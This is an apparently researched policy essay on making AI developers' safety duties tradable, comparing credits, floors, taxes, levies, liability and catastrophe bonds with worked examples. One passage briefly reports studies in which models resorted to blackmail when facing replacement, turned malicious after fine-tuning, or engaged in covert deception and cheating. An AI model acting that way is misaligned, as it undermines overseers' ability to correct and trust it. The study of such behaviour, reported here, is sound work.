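An audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the firm being audited. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

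For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also remeasured pollution at some plants to check the auditors' work, and in the second year they paid more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected honest reports.

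The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped. Remeasuring pollution is also easier than repeating an AI evaluation. Still, a testing-credit scheme could copy the whole arrangement at little cost. A $500,000 fee on each $15 million credit could pay for the second evaluators, and developers would have no part in choosing them.

### What California's new laws would supply

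California began to create an auditing profession for AI when the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set out by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply for this status, qualify for it, and lose it. They must have enough technical expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay the auditors market rates, but the payment can't depend on the results.

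AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a developer has the internal controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may do this work. That is two years after the signers of the White House accord are due to have hired their own auditors. Auditors can't check their own work or have a financial interest in the developer beyond a reasonable fee. Someone who has left a developer must wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for there. Auditors must keep their records for 10 years, and the agency can remove those that break the rules.

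A credit market could use much of this, including a pool of qualified checkers, rules on conflicts of interest and records that a regulator could examine later. SB 813 also sets up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could help define a unit of testing.

But neither law creates demand for credits. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an assessor, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a modest incentive to hire one, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

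An earlier draft of SB 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, came closer to what a market would need. Under that draft, a new commission would have written minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The gap between the two could have served as a basis for credits. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed their removal.

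The laws also let the company choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Banning payment by results helps, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again. Neither law provides for assigning auditors at random or repeating a sample of their work. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer, but not to the state or the public, so a regulator that issued credits would need a separate power to see it.

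## Tradable duties to fund safety research

A duty to fund safety research suits trading better than a duty to test models, because developers can adopt methods that others discover and publish. The research duty could also be set as a number that a developer can exceed, such as a minimum share of its computing power for that research.

### The shares people have proposed

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

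In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, and it formed a team to do the work. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Both heads of the team left that month, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

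Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised computing power would have shrunk as a share of the company's total. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of today's amount is 5% of what it has a year later. A legal duty would have to be set as a share of the developer's current computing power.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project asked for much more (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026). It suggested that each company use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models.

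In November, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ptd (2026) made a milder proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ptd wants companies to commit 25% of their computing power to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The 205 threshold comes from a comparison with Chernobyl, which cost about $700 billion. The worst AI attack so far arguably cost $3–6 billion, when the best public model scored 169. Chernobyl's cost is seven or eight doublings higher, so if danger doubles every 5 points, AI would reach the scale of Chernobyl at around 205. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified and calls the demand "obviously, not enough".

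All of these duties would apply to each company separately, and no proposal appears to suggest that one company could meet its duty by paying another. IFP, a Washington think tank, comes a little closer by proposing incentives for companies to move resources from automated AI research to safety research or wider use of AI once the automated research crosses a risk threshold.

A 25% minimum would certainly bind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. A quarter of all its computing power would be at least four times as much. But IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A duty based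 on spending would count salaries too, though a company could then meet part of it by paying its researchers more.

### One year with three developers

Suppose a law requires every developer to use 10% of its computing power for safety research and to publish the results. A developer may do the research itself, buy credits from another developer that does more than it owes, or pay an approved outside institute to do it. If developers A, B and C have 500, 300 and 200 units of computing power, they owe 50, 30 and 20 units respectively.

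A has a large safety team and does 65 units during the year. An auditor confirms the amount, and the regulator issues A 15 credits for its surplus. B does 20 units and buys 10 of the credits. C does 10 units, buys A's other 5 credits, and pays the institute to do 5 more units. In December B and C hand in their credits, and the regulator cancels them.

An extra unit costs A $10 million in chips and staff. B and C would have to hire people and build new tools, so each of their last 10 units would have cost B $16 million and C $18 million. The institute charges $11 million per unit, which just covers its costs, but it has room for only 5 units. A's credits sell for $12 million.

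| | A | B | C | Institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research owed, units | 50 | 30 | 20 | – | 100 |
| Safety research done, units | 65 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Payments, $ million | receives 180 | pays 120 | pays 115 | receives 55 | 0 |
| Gain from trade, $ million | 30 | 40 | 65 | 0 | 135 |

### Paying the people who do it best

The main argument for such a scheme is that published research is a shared good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long hoped that good safety practice at one company would spread to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that safety innovations "once published, could be adopted by other companies". If these innovations fully protect every developer's models, total risk is the same whichever developer does the research.

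Who does the research does matter, because some do it better than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes different strengths and gaps at each company. In the July 2025 edition, its panel gave Anthropic a C+ and Meta and xAI a D, although those grades covered governance and openness as well as research. If C's researchers would spend the year repeating what A's team already knows, C's money will achieve more at A or at the institute. C would lose some of the in-house expertise it needs in an emergency, but doing a minimum amount of its own research could limit that loss.

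However, a market in computing power wouldn't necessarily send the money to the best researchers. B needs 10 credits and doesn't care what the research finds, so it buys the cheapest ones. Suppose C has so many idle chips that safety research costs it only $6 million per unit. C will then do all 20 of its own units and sell B another 10 for less than the $10 million each would cost A. The industry still does 100 units, but C's weak team does the extra 10, and A does only the 50 it owes.

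A regulator could prevent this by letting only approved projects earn credits. A panel of researchers could choose the projects, as with government research grants. The price of credits would then reflect the cost of research that experts think is worth doing, but the panel rather than the market would decide which teams were best.

### How far findings carry over

Tools for finding problems seem to carry over well from one developer's models to another's. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, and tried it on 14 frontier models from several developers. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in fictional companies where they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail, so a warning from one company's tests was useful to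 the others.

Outside researchers have also helped developers. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in an open-weight model from Alibaba. Within months OpenAI traced the behaviour to patterns inside its model and found that training it on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

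But some findings apply only to closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues used a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, to generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the trait only if both had started from the same or a very similar base model. A developer that learned how to block this effect in its own models might have little to teach a company that uses a different base model.

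There is less evidence on whether a fix for one developer's models works on another's. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported on training that taught models to reason about rules against deception. The training cut covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both are OpenAI models, so the study doesn't show whether the training would work on Claude or Gemini. Gray Swan's results suggest that whatever OpenAI does to prevent cheating had not spread to Grok, though OpenAI may not have published all of it.

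Secrecy could remove much of the benefit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

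Developers would raise the same objection to a duty to publish safety research, and sometimes they would be right. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could also help criminals. A law could let a developer count unpublished research towards its own duty but not sell credits for it, so that B could never replace its own work with research it couldn't read.

### Safety research that also makes models better

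Much safety research also improves what a model can do. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards safer AI. Developers later used the method to turn raw language models into ChatGPT and its rivals. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Developers could therefore relabel commercial research as safety research, and trading would give them more reason to do so. Suppose A already spends 15 units a year on making its models follow instructions, and does 50 units of other safety research. If it reports all 65 units as safety research, it can sell 15 credits for $180 million without doing anything new. B and C buy the credits and do less safety research themselves, so the industry's new safety research falls from 100 units to 85. Without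 trading, A could use the relabelled units only to meet its own duty, and would gain nothing by reporting more than 50.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would count doubtful work as capability research, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't. They would also largely ignore work that needs little computing power. Counting doubtful work as capability research would make it harder for developers to relabel such research as safety work. But research that improved both safety and capability would earn no credits, even if it was the most useful safety work available, so developers might do too little of it.

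Lifland and colleagues try to avoid having to judge whether research is about safety or capabilities. Their rule would require a company to publish all the code and results from the computing it counts as safety work, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check only that it had published them. A company that passed off valuable capability research as safety work would be giving that research to its rivals, and outsiders would notice the worst cases.

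Credits would weaken this deterrent. Without trading, A has no reason to publish more relabelled research than it owes. If credits sell for $12 million, it gains by relabelling and publishing any extra unit of existing work that costs it less than that in lost advantage. Publishing this work would also help every other developer, at home and abroad, build more powerful models. And since auditors wouldn't judge the content, a developer could earn credits for experiments that advanced neither safety nor capability.

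### What a verified disclosure would show

Any version of the duty needs reliable figures on how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use. The company logs every job it runs, including the chips used, the hours, and who started it. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into work that advances capability and work that doesn't, counting anything that does both as capability. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly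 chosen non-capability projects. An auditor verifies the report.

In one hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for customers, 4% for other research and 4% for programs that watch for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. A market would need to treat the last three categories differently. Published research can help other developers, but a program that blocks misuse of one company's model does not protect another company's model, so it should earn no credits. Idle chips should earn none either.

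These reports would let a regulator calculate what each developer owed and roughly what it had done. But a credit depends on the difference between those two figures, which may be small compared with the errors in them. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, the error for A is 30 units, twice the surplus it wants to sell. A regulator could issue credits only for the part of a surplus that exceeded the likely error, but then A would have nothing to sell.

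Companies would also have to change how they keep records. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that its 6% estimate relied on rough labels for a single week. Even with better records, a disclosure would reveal little about the quality of the research, though outside researchers could judge the 30 project descriptions.

### How much risk could the money buy down?

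Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much a single developer could reduce risk by moving computing power into safety research. The model starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer uses 50% of it for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety.

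More capable models are more dangerous, and safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later model. If the developer spends a share *s* of its computing power on safety, the speed at which it learns, relative to the speed at 5%, is

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, since the developer gets it by watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated computing, so raising the dedicated share from 5% to 14.8% makes overall learning only 36% faster.

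Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and repeats the analysis with 25%. A regulator then looks for the safest way to divide the computing power within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, and no new level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

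If the developer diverts a constant share of computing from customers throughout, safety gets 14.8% of all computing and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the developer instead puts more than a third of its computing into safety at first and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early research protects against more of the later danger, and it takes less from customers because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 25%, the same early effort lowers it to 14%. In both cases, this approach roughly halves the total hazard over the period.

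These figures depend heavily on how productive safety research is. In the model, a year of research at the 5% share cuts the danger from every later AI model by almost two thirds. Gan chose that rate so that a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a drop based on another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumes that old findings keep working on stronger AI models and that the danger ends when the period does.

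Computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research delays the day when its chips become free. If customers can use more than about 63.5% of all computing power after that, they lose a lot from the delay, so taking chips from them now does less harm. If they can use less, the developer should also slow its capability research. However, allowing cuts to capability research improves the best result by less than one percentage point unless the regulator accepts larger losses for customers.

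The answer changes when research already takes a larger share of computing. Gan finds that when the share is above 64%, slowing research is the cheaper way to free up computing for safety, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%, but Gan concludes that extra safety computing at Anthropic should probably come from capability research.

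A tradable duty wouldn't make a developer follow that advice. The developer would take chips from whichever use was least valuable to it, and if it were in a race, it would probably protect its capability research.

Gan's model has only one developer, so it can't show whether trading between developers would help. It does suggest that more safety research could prevent a lot of harm, if the research is as productive as Gan assumes. The finding on timing also supports banking, because a developer that did more safety research now and less later would reduce risk, so long as the early findings still worked on later models.

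The learning formula gives a rough idea of what trading would require. Suppose two equally large developers each spend 15% of their computing power on safety, and one then pays the other to do two thirds of its share. The seller goes up to 25% and learns 18% faster than before, while the buyer goes down to 5% and learns 27% slower. Even if every finding carries over, their combined learning falls by about 4%. To make up for this, the seller's researchers would have to be about 45% more productive than the buyer's. A gap that large is plausible between a strong team and a weak one, but much less so between two companies that both do serious research.

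Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the model to three competing developers, still without trading. Requiring each of them to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because they respond to the extra safety by racing faster. A common limit on the share they put into capability research lowers the chance to 4%.

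## Trading compared with fixed rules, taxes and liability

A government could get more safety work out of AI developers without creating a market. It could order each developer to do a fixed amount, tax those that fall short, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. The table shows how firms A and B would respond, using the earlier risk formula for work that protects only the firm that does it. Credits cost $15 million each. The tax is also $15 million per unit that a firm falls short of a high benchmark, such as 25 units. A catastrophe does $21.6 billion of damage, a figure chosen so that full liability makes B do 10 units.

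| | Cost of safety work, $ million | Total yearly risk | Value to B of cutting its marginal cost from 3*q* to 2*q*, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty of 10 units each | 200 | 1.99% | 50 |
| Same duty, free trade | 150 | 2.49% | 18.75 |
| Same duty, trade, and a floor of 8 units each | 168 | 2.07% | 32 |
| Tax on missing units | 150 | 2.49% | 18.75 |
| Liability, firms can pay in full | 263 | 1.5% | 59 |
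| Liability, firms can pay at most $5 billion | 70 | 3.27% | 14 |

The tax and free trade give the same results because B faces the same price either way. B does 5 units and pays for the rest, so a tax also lets laggards stay behind, though the money goes to the government instead of a rival. The two differ when the regulator has misjudged costs. If every unit turns out to cost $3 million more than expected, developers still do 20 units under trading, but they do only 16 under the tax, which raises risk to 3.04%.

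Fixed rules are the easiest to check. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of an open-pit mine, where the pollution seeping into the ground is hard to measure but an inspector can see whether the required equipment has been installed. Montero's *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* (2005) gives this as a reason why regulators still use fixed rules for small polluters. Similarly, an AI regulator could confirm that a developer had run a required test much more easily than it could count the units in a whole safety programme, as both a tax and a market would require.

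Any of these policies could be repealed, some more easily than others. Congress removed the fuel-economy fine through a budget law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and it could remove a tax on AI developers in the same way. NHTSA took almost ten months to go from proposing weaker fuel-economy standards to issuing the final rule, which ran to 892 pages, according to Roll Call. Trading is also politically vulnerable because it makes companies pay their rivals, which the U.S. Department of Transportation cited as a reason to end it. Liability is harder to remove because it rests mainly on court decisions in fifty states, although Congress largely shielded gun makers from it in 2005.

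### Prices against quantities

Economists usually choose between a tax and a fixed quantity with a test from Weitzman's paper. If a regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it could reach the same result with either. In practice it must choose before it knows the costs, and it will get something wrong whichever it picks. The average advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = (σ² / 2*C″*²) × (*B″* + *C″*).

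Here *C″* is how fast marginal cost rises with each extra unit, and *B″* is how fast marginal benefit changes, which is negative because each extra unit adds less benefit than the last. σ² measures how wrong the regulator's estimate of marginal cost is likely to be. A price is better if Δ is positive, which happens when marginal benefit falls more slowly than marginal cost rises.

For A and B together, marginal cost rises by $0.75 million per unit. Suppose it is equally likely to turn out $3 million higher or lower than expected. The first part of the formula is then 9 / (2 × 0.75²) = 8. If marginal benefit falls by $0.25 million per unit, the tax is better by 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = $4 million a year on average. If marginal benefit falls by $3 million per unit, the fixed quantity is better by $18 million. Under the tax, the firms do 16 units when costs are high and 24 when they are low. Varying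 the quantity this way saves money, but it does a lot of harm if 16 units are much worse than 20.

Weitzman shows that uncertainty about benefits, which the formula leaves out, matters if costs and benefits tend to rise together. This may well happen in AI, since a more capable model is probably both harder to make safe and more dangerous if it isn't. A tax would then lead developers to do less safety work just when it was most valuable, which favours a fixed quantity.

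The test also seems to hold when several governments regulate at once. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each government should apply it to its own costs and benefits if the uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions. That condition is doubtful for AI, because the same few developers would face the rules in Europe, California and New York.

Banking changes the comparison because it makes today's price follow the price that firms expect in future. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* shows that a government acting in the public interest can use this link to correct its mistakes by adjusting the quantity as it learns, and so would never prefer a tax. But the paper qualifies this result for governments that change policy partly because of political "noise", and American car makers have faced many such changes.

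### What a threshold of harm implies

If safety work prevents a catastrophe only above a sharp threshold, there is a strong case for fixing the quantity rather than the price. Weitzman imagines a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and the military to supply them would be inefficient, because some could provide flights much more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight might bring too few planes. Similarly, if 20 units of safety work prevented a catastrophe and 19 did not, a tax that delivered only 16 units half the time would be a terrible policy.

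Such a threshold is a good reason to fix the quantity only if the regulator knows roughly where it is, and AI regulators don't. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 units. Each extra unit in that range then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so marginal benefit is flat, *B″* is zero, and a tax is the better choice under the test.

A strong case for fixing the total doesn't by itself justify trading. Weitzman's basic model has only one producer, so it leaves no room for trade. In the version with many producers, the regulator either sets one price for all of them or assigns each a quantity. The price does better as the producers' costs become more independent of each other, because it shifts work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. Trading would give a fixed total the same advantage, but only if the benefit depends on the total alone. If each developer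 needs 8 units of work to keep its own model contained, the regulator has to fix each developer's amount. Free trade would leave B at 5 units, too few to contain its model, even though the industry total was on target.

### A floor plus trade

A law could combine trading with a fixed rule by requiring each firm to do a minimum itself and letting it buy the rest. If each firm owes 10 units and must do at least 8 itself, B buys 2 credits from A, so A does 12 units and B does 8.

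| Floor, units per firm | Work done by A and B | Total cost, $ million | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no trade) | 10 and 10 | 200 | 1.99% |
| 9 | 11 and 9 | 182 | 2.01% |
| 8 | 12 and 8 | 168 | 2.07% |
| 7 | 13 and 7 | 158 | 2.17% |
| 6 | 14 and 6 | 152 | 2.31% |
| None (free trade) | 15 and 5 | 150 | 2.49% |

A floor of 8 keeps $32 million of the $50 million saving and adds 0.08 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.5 under unrestricted trading. The first unit traded saves $18 million and adds almost no risk, because A's extra protection nearly makes up for what B loses. The fifth saves only $2 million and adds almost 0.2 percentage points of risk.

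The government could also use part of the saving to remove the added risk. If it kept B at 8 units and raised A's work to 12.8 units, risk would return to 1.99% at a cost of $178 million, which is $22 million less than the fixed duty costs. Reaching the same risk with free trade would cost $231 million.

These results depend on the two models being equally hazardous. If B's model is twice as hazardous as A's, the floor of 8 lets risk rise from 2.98% to 3.38%. That increase is harder to dismiss, though the risk is still much lower than the 4.48% under free trade. The floor also doesn't fix a weak baseline. If A would do 15 units anyway, B can still buy 2 credits that lead to no new work, and total work falls from 25 units to 23, rather than to 20 without the floor.

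American fuel-economy law sets a floor of this kind through a separate minimum for domestic cars. The U.S. Code puts this minimum at 27.5 mpg or 92% of the average that the government projects for all passenger cars, whichever is higher. The section on credits, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Credits for Exceeding Average Fuel Economy Standards*, says that these cars must reach the minimum "without regard to any trading of credits from other manufacturers".

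If the projected average is 40 mpg, the minimum for a maker's domestic cars is 36.8 mpg. A maker whose own standard is 41 mpg and whose domestic cars average 38 can buy credits to cover the gap. If its domestic cars average 35, it can't use purchased credits to reach the minimum, so it must improve the cars or pay the fine.

A parallel clause stops a maker from meeting the minimum with credits from its own imports or trucks, but it refers to section 32904(b)(4), while the minimum is in 32902(b)(4). This looks like a drafting mistake, and the regulation published by NHTSA (2010) still bars makers from meeting the minimum with either traded credits or credits transferred from their other fleets.

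The law also protects the floor better than it protects trading. It requires each maker to meet the floor ("shall") but only allows the Transportation Secretary to set up a trading programme ("may"), so an agency can propose to end trading without asking Congress. This precedent shows that a legislature can write a floor for AI in two or three sentences. It is weaker evidence that a floor improves safety, since Congress probably cared more about keeping small-car production in America. And now that the fine is zero, a maker pays no penalty for missing either the floor or the standard.

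### A levy for shared research

Much of the benefit of trading comes from giving work to whoever does it best, and a government can also do that by buying the work directly. Suppose A and B each must do 8 units and pay $24 million into a public fund, which then pays A $12 million per unit for 4 more units. A's net cost is $48 million and B's is $120 million, compared with $50 million and $150 million under the fixed duty. The work and its total cost are the same as with the floor of 8, but the firms don't bargain with each other.

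A levy would avoid several problems of a small market. B wouldn't have to reveal its plans to a rival, A couldn't slow B down by refusing to sell credits, and nobody could hoard them. The fund could invite bids from universities and independent institutes as well as developers, and could require the winners to publish their results. It would also pay only for work it had commissioned, so A would find it harder to collect money for research it was doing anyway.

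Such funding may be needed even if AI developers have to pay for all the harm they cause. Weil, a law professor, proposes that rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* but concedes that developers would still do too little safety research, because a developer that publishes a useful method bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Weil suggests prizes and government subsidies. A levy would make the industry pay for them.

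The drawback of a levy is that its benefit depends on how well the fund spends the money. From 1983, American power companies paid a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity towards a permanent store for radioactive waste. When the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after a court ruling, the fund held more than $30 billion and the country still had no permanent store. A levy also fixes how much developers pay rather than how much research gets done, so the fund would buy less research if research became more expensive.

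### Making developers pay for harm

Liability charges firms for harm rather than for missing safety work. In the example, a firm that must pay $21.6 billion for a catastrophe will add safety work until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected damages. Firm A does 15 units and Firm B does 10, and the regulator doesn't need to know either firm's costs or count units of work. Liability also gives B more reason to improve than any other policy in the table does.

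Current American law mostly falls short of this. Under the negligence standard, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts judge that narrowly. Weil gives the example of a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. The same rule applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger.

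The bigger problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. If A and B can lose at most $5 billion each, A does 8.5 units and B does 4.8, and risk rises to 3.27%, the worst result in the table. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, courts can use them to charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, the limit is 10 times that loss. Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened.

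Weil calls liability the best tool for most of the policy problems that AI raises. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give it a supporting role and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They point out that victims may not be able to trace harm to a particular model and that cases can take years or decades. Liability could also reward overconfidence, because the developers most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers. For catastrophic risk, van der Merwe and her coauthors seem to have the better argument, since the threat of damages is weakest for the largest harms.

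### When the firm that caused harm had bought its compliance

Suppose B buys 5 credits, does only 5 units of safety work itself, and then its model causes a disaster. B has obeyed the law, but that wouldn't necessarily protect it in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts normally treat compliance with regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence. If other developers test a model for ten months before release and B tested for five, the credits it bought from A will not help it much.

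If a developer buys safety credits and its model then causes a disaster, it makes sense to hold the buyer responsible, because it chose to do less safety work and controls the model. If the seller had to pay for the buyer's disaster, it would charge far more for credits or stop selling them. The seller should be liable for its own conduct, such as selling credits for work it never did.

Liability would also stop many of the worst trades. If B would have to pay $10 billion for a catastrophe, skipping its tenth unit would add about $15 million to its expected damages. Buying a credit for $15 million instead of doing that unit would save B only $13.5 million, so B would do the work. But if the credit pays for published research that protects B's model equally well, B's expected damages don't rise and it would still buy the credit. B would therefore tend to buy only the credits that do no harm,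 as long as it could pay the damages and expected a court to award them.

A legislature could easily ruin this by shielding from lawsuits any developer that met its duty, even by buying credits. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a shield limited to firms that follow the rules would discourage them from doing more than the rules require. Shielding developers that comply by buying credits would be worse, because it would protect one developer on the basis of tests that another had run on a different model.

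### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Compulsory insurance could ensure there is money to compensate victims. The United States has required it for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps what the industry must pay. Insurers have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think insurers do less of this than people assume. Insurers also have no record of past losses from AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and a single catastrophe could cost more than any of them can pay.

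In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds to fill this gap. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes to pay for the damage.

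Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so a developer would pay 10–14% of the bonds' value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could total $350–500 million. That is less than a thousandth of the Chernobyl disaster's estimated cost of $700 billion, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. A government could also make the bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

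The bonds let B pay investors to bear part of the financial loss from a disaster, but B keeps its safety duties, such as testing its model. On its own, this transfer would weaken B's incentive to be careful, so the proposal ties each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices.

At the starting size, that incentive would be small. A developer with $100 million of bonds that improved its rating enough to cut its rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, while A's eleventh unit of safety work costs $10.5 million. The index would also have to measure safety well enough to set a price, a problem that risk-weighted permits share.

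Much depends on what triggers a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would be quicker, but the payout might not match the harm. Reti and Weil also consider paying out when losses across the industry pass some level, but they warn that this could make all developers share the cost of one developer's carelessness.

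### Should a safety duty be for sale?

Some philosophers object to trading even when it works. Robert Goodin's *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994) compares pollution charges and permits to the medieval church's sale of pardons for sins. On this view, a government has no right to sell permission to do wrong, and payment doesn't make the act less wrong. Michael Sandel's *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute* (1997), a newspaper article about the Kyoto climate treaty, argues that trading turns a fine, which expresses disapproval, into a mere fee. Sandel also worried that rich countries would buy their way out of a sacrifice everyone ought to share.

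Economists replied that emitting some carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself. Everybody does it, and the harm comes from the total. If trading makes it cheaper to cut the total, a country can afford to cut more, and it seems odd to accept higher emissions for the sake of purer motives.

This is a good reply for carbon, and probably for published safety research, where people are equally well protected whoever pays. It is much less convincing for a duty to test one's own model, because people whom B's model might harm can reasonably expect B itself to check it. A floor partly answers this objection, because B can't trade away the part of the duty it owes those people.

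Sandel's worry about fees is partly a prediction about behaviour. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a similar idea in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), at ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres began charging parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for coming more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled there, while there was no such rise at the other four. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt they were paying for a service.

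Later studies in other settings had mixed results. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer where local authorities faced fines for failing to find them a place in care, which fits the Haifa result. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that customers of a video-rental chain who had paid a late fee were less likely to return their next films late, especially if the fee was large.

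Researchers similarly disagree about whether markets themselves weaken moral concern. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people a choice between €10 and saving a mouse that would otherwise be killed. About 46% took the money when deciding alone, while more than 70% accepted €10 or less when bargaining in a market. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) found that people who made the choice repeatedly on their own became about as callous as those in the market, so repetition may explain the result better than trading does.

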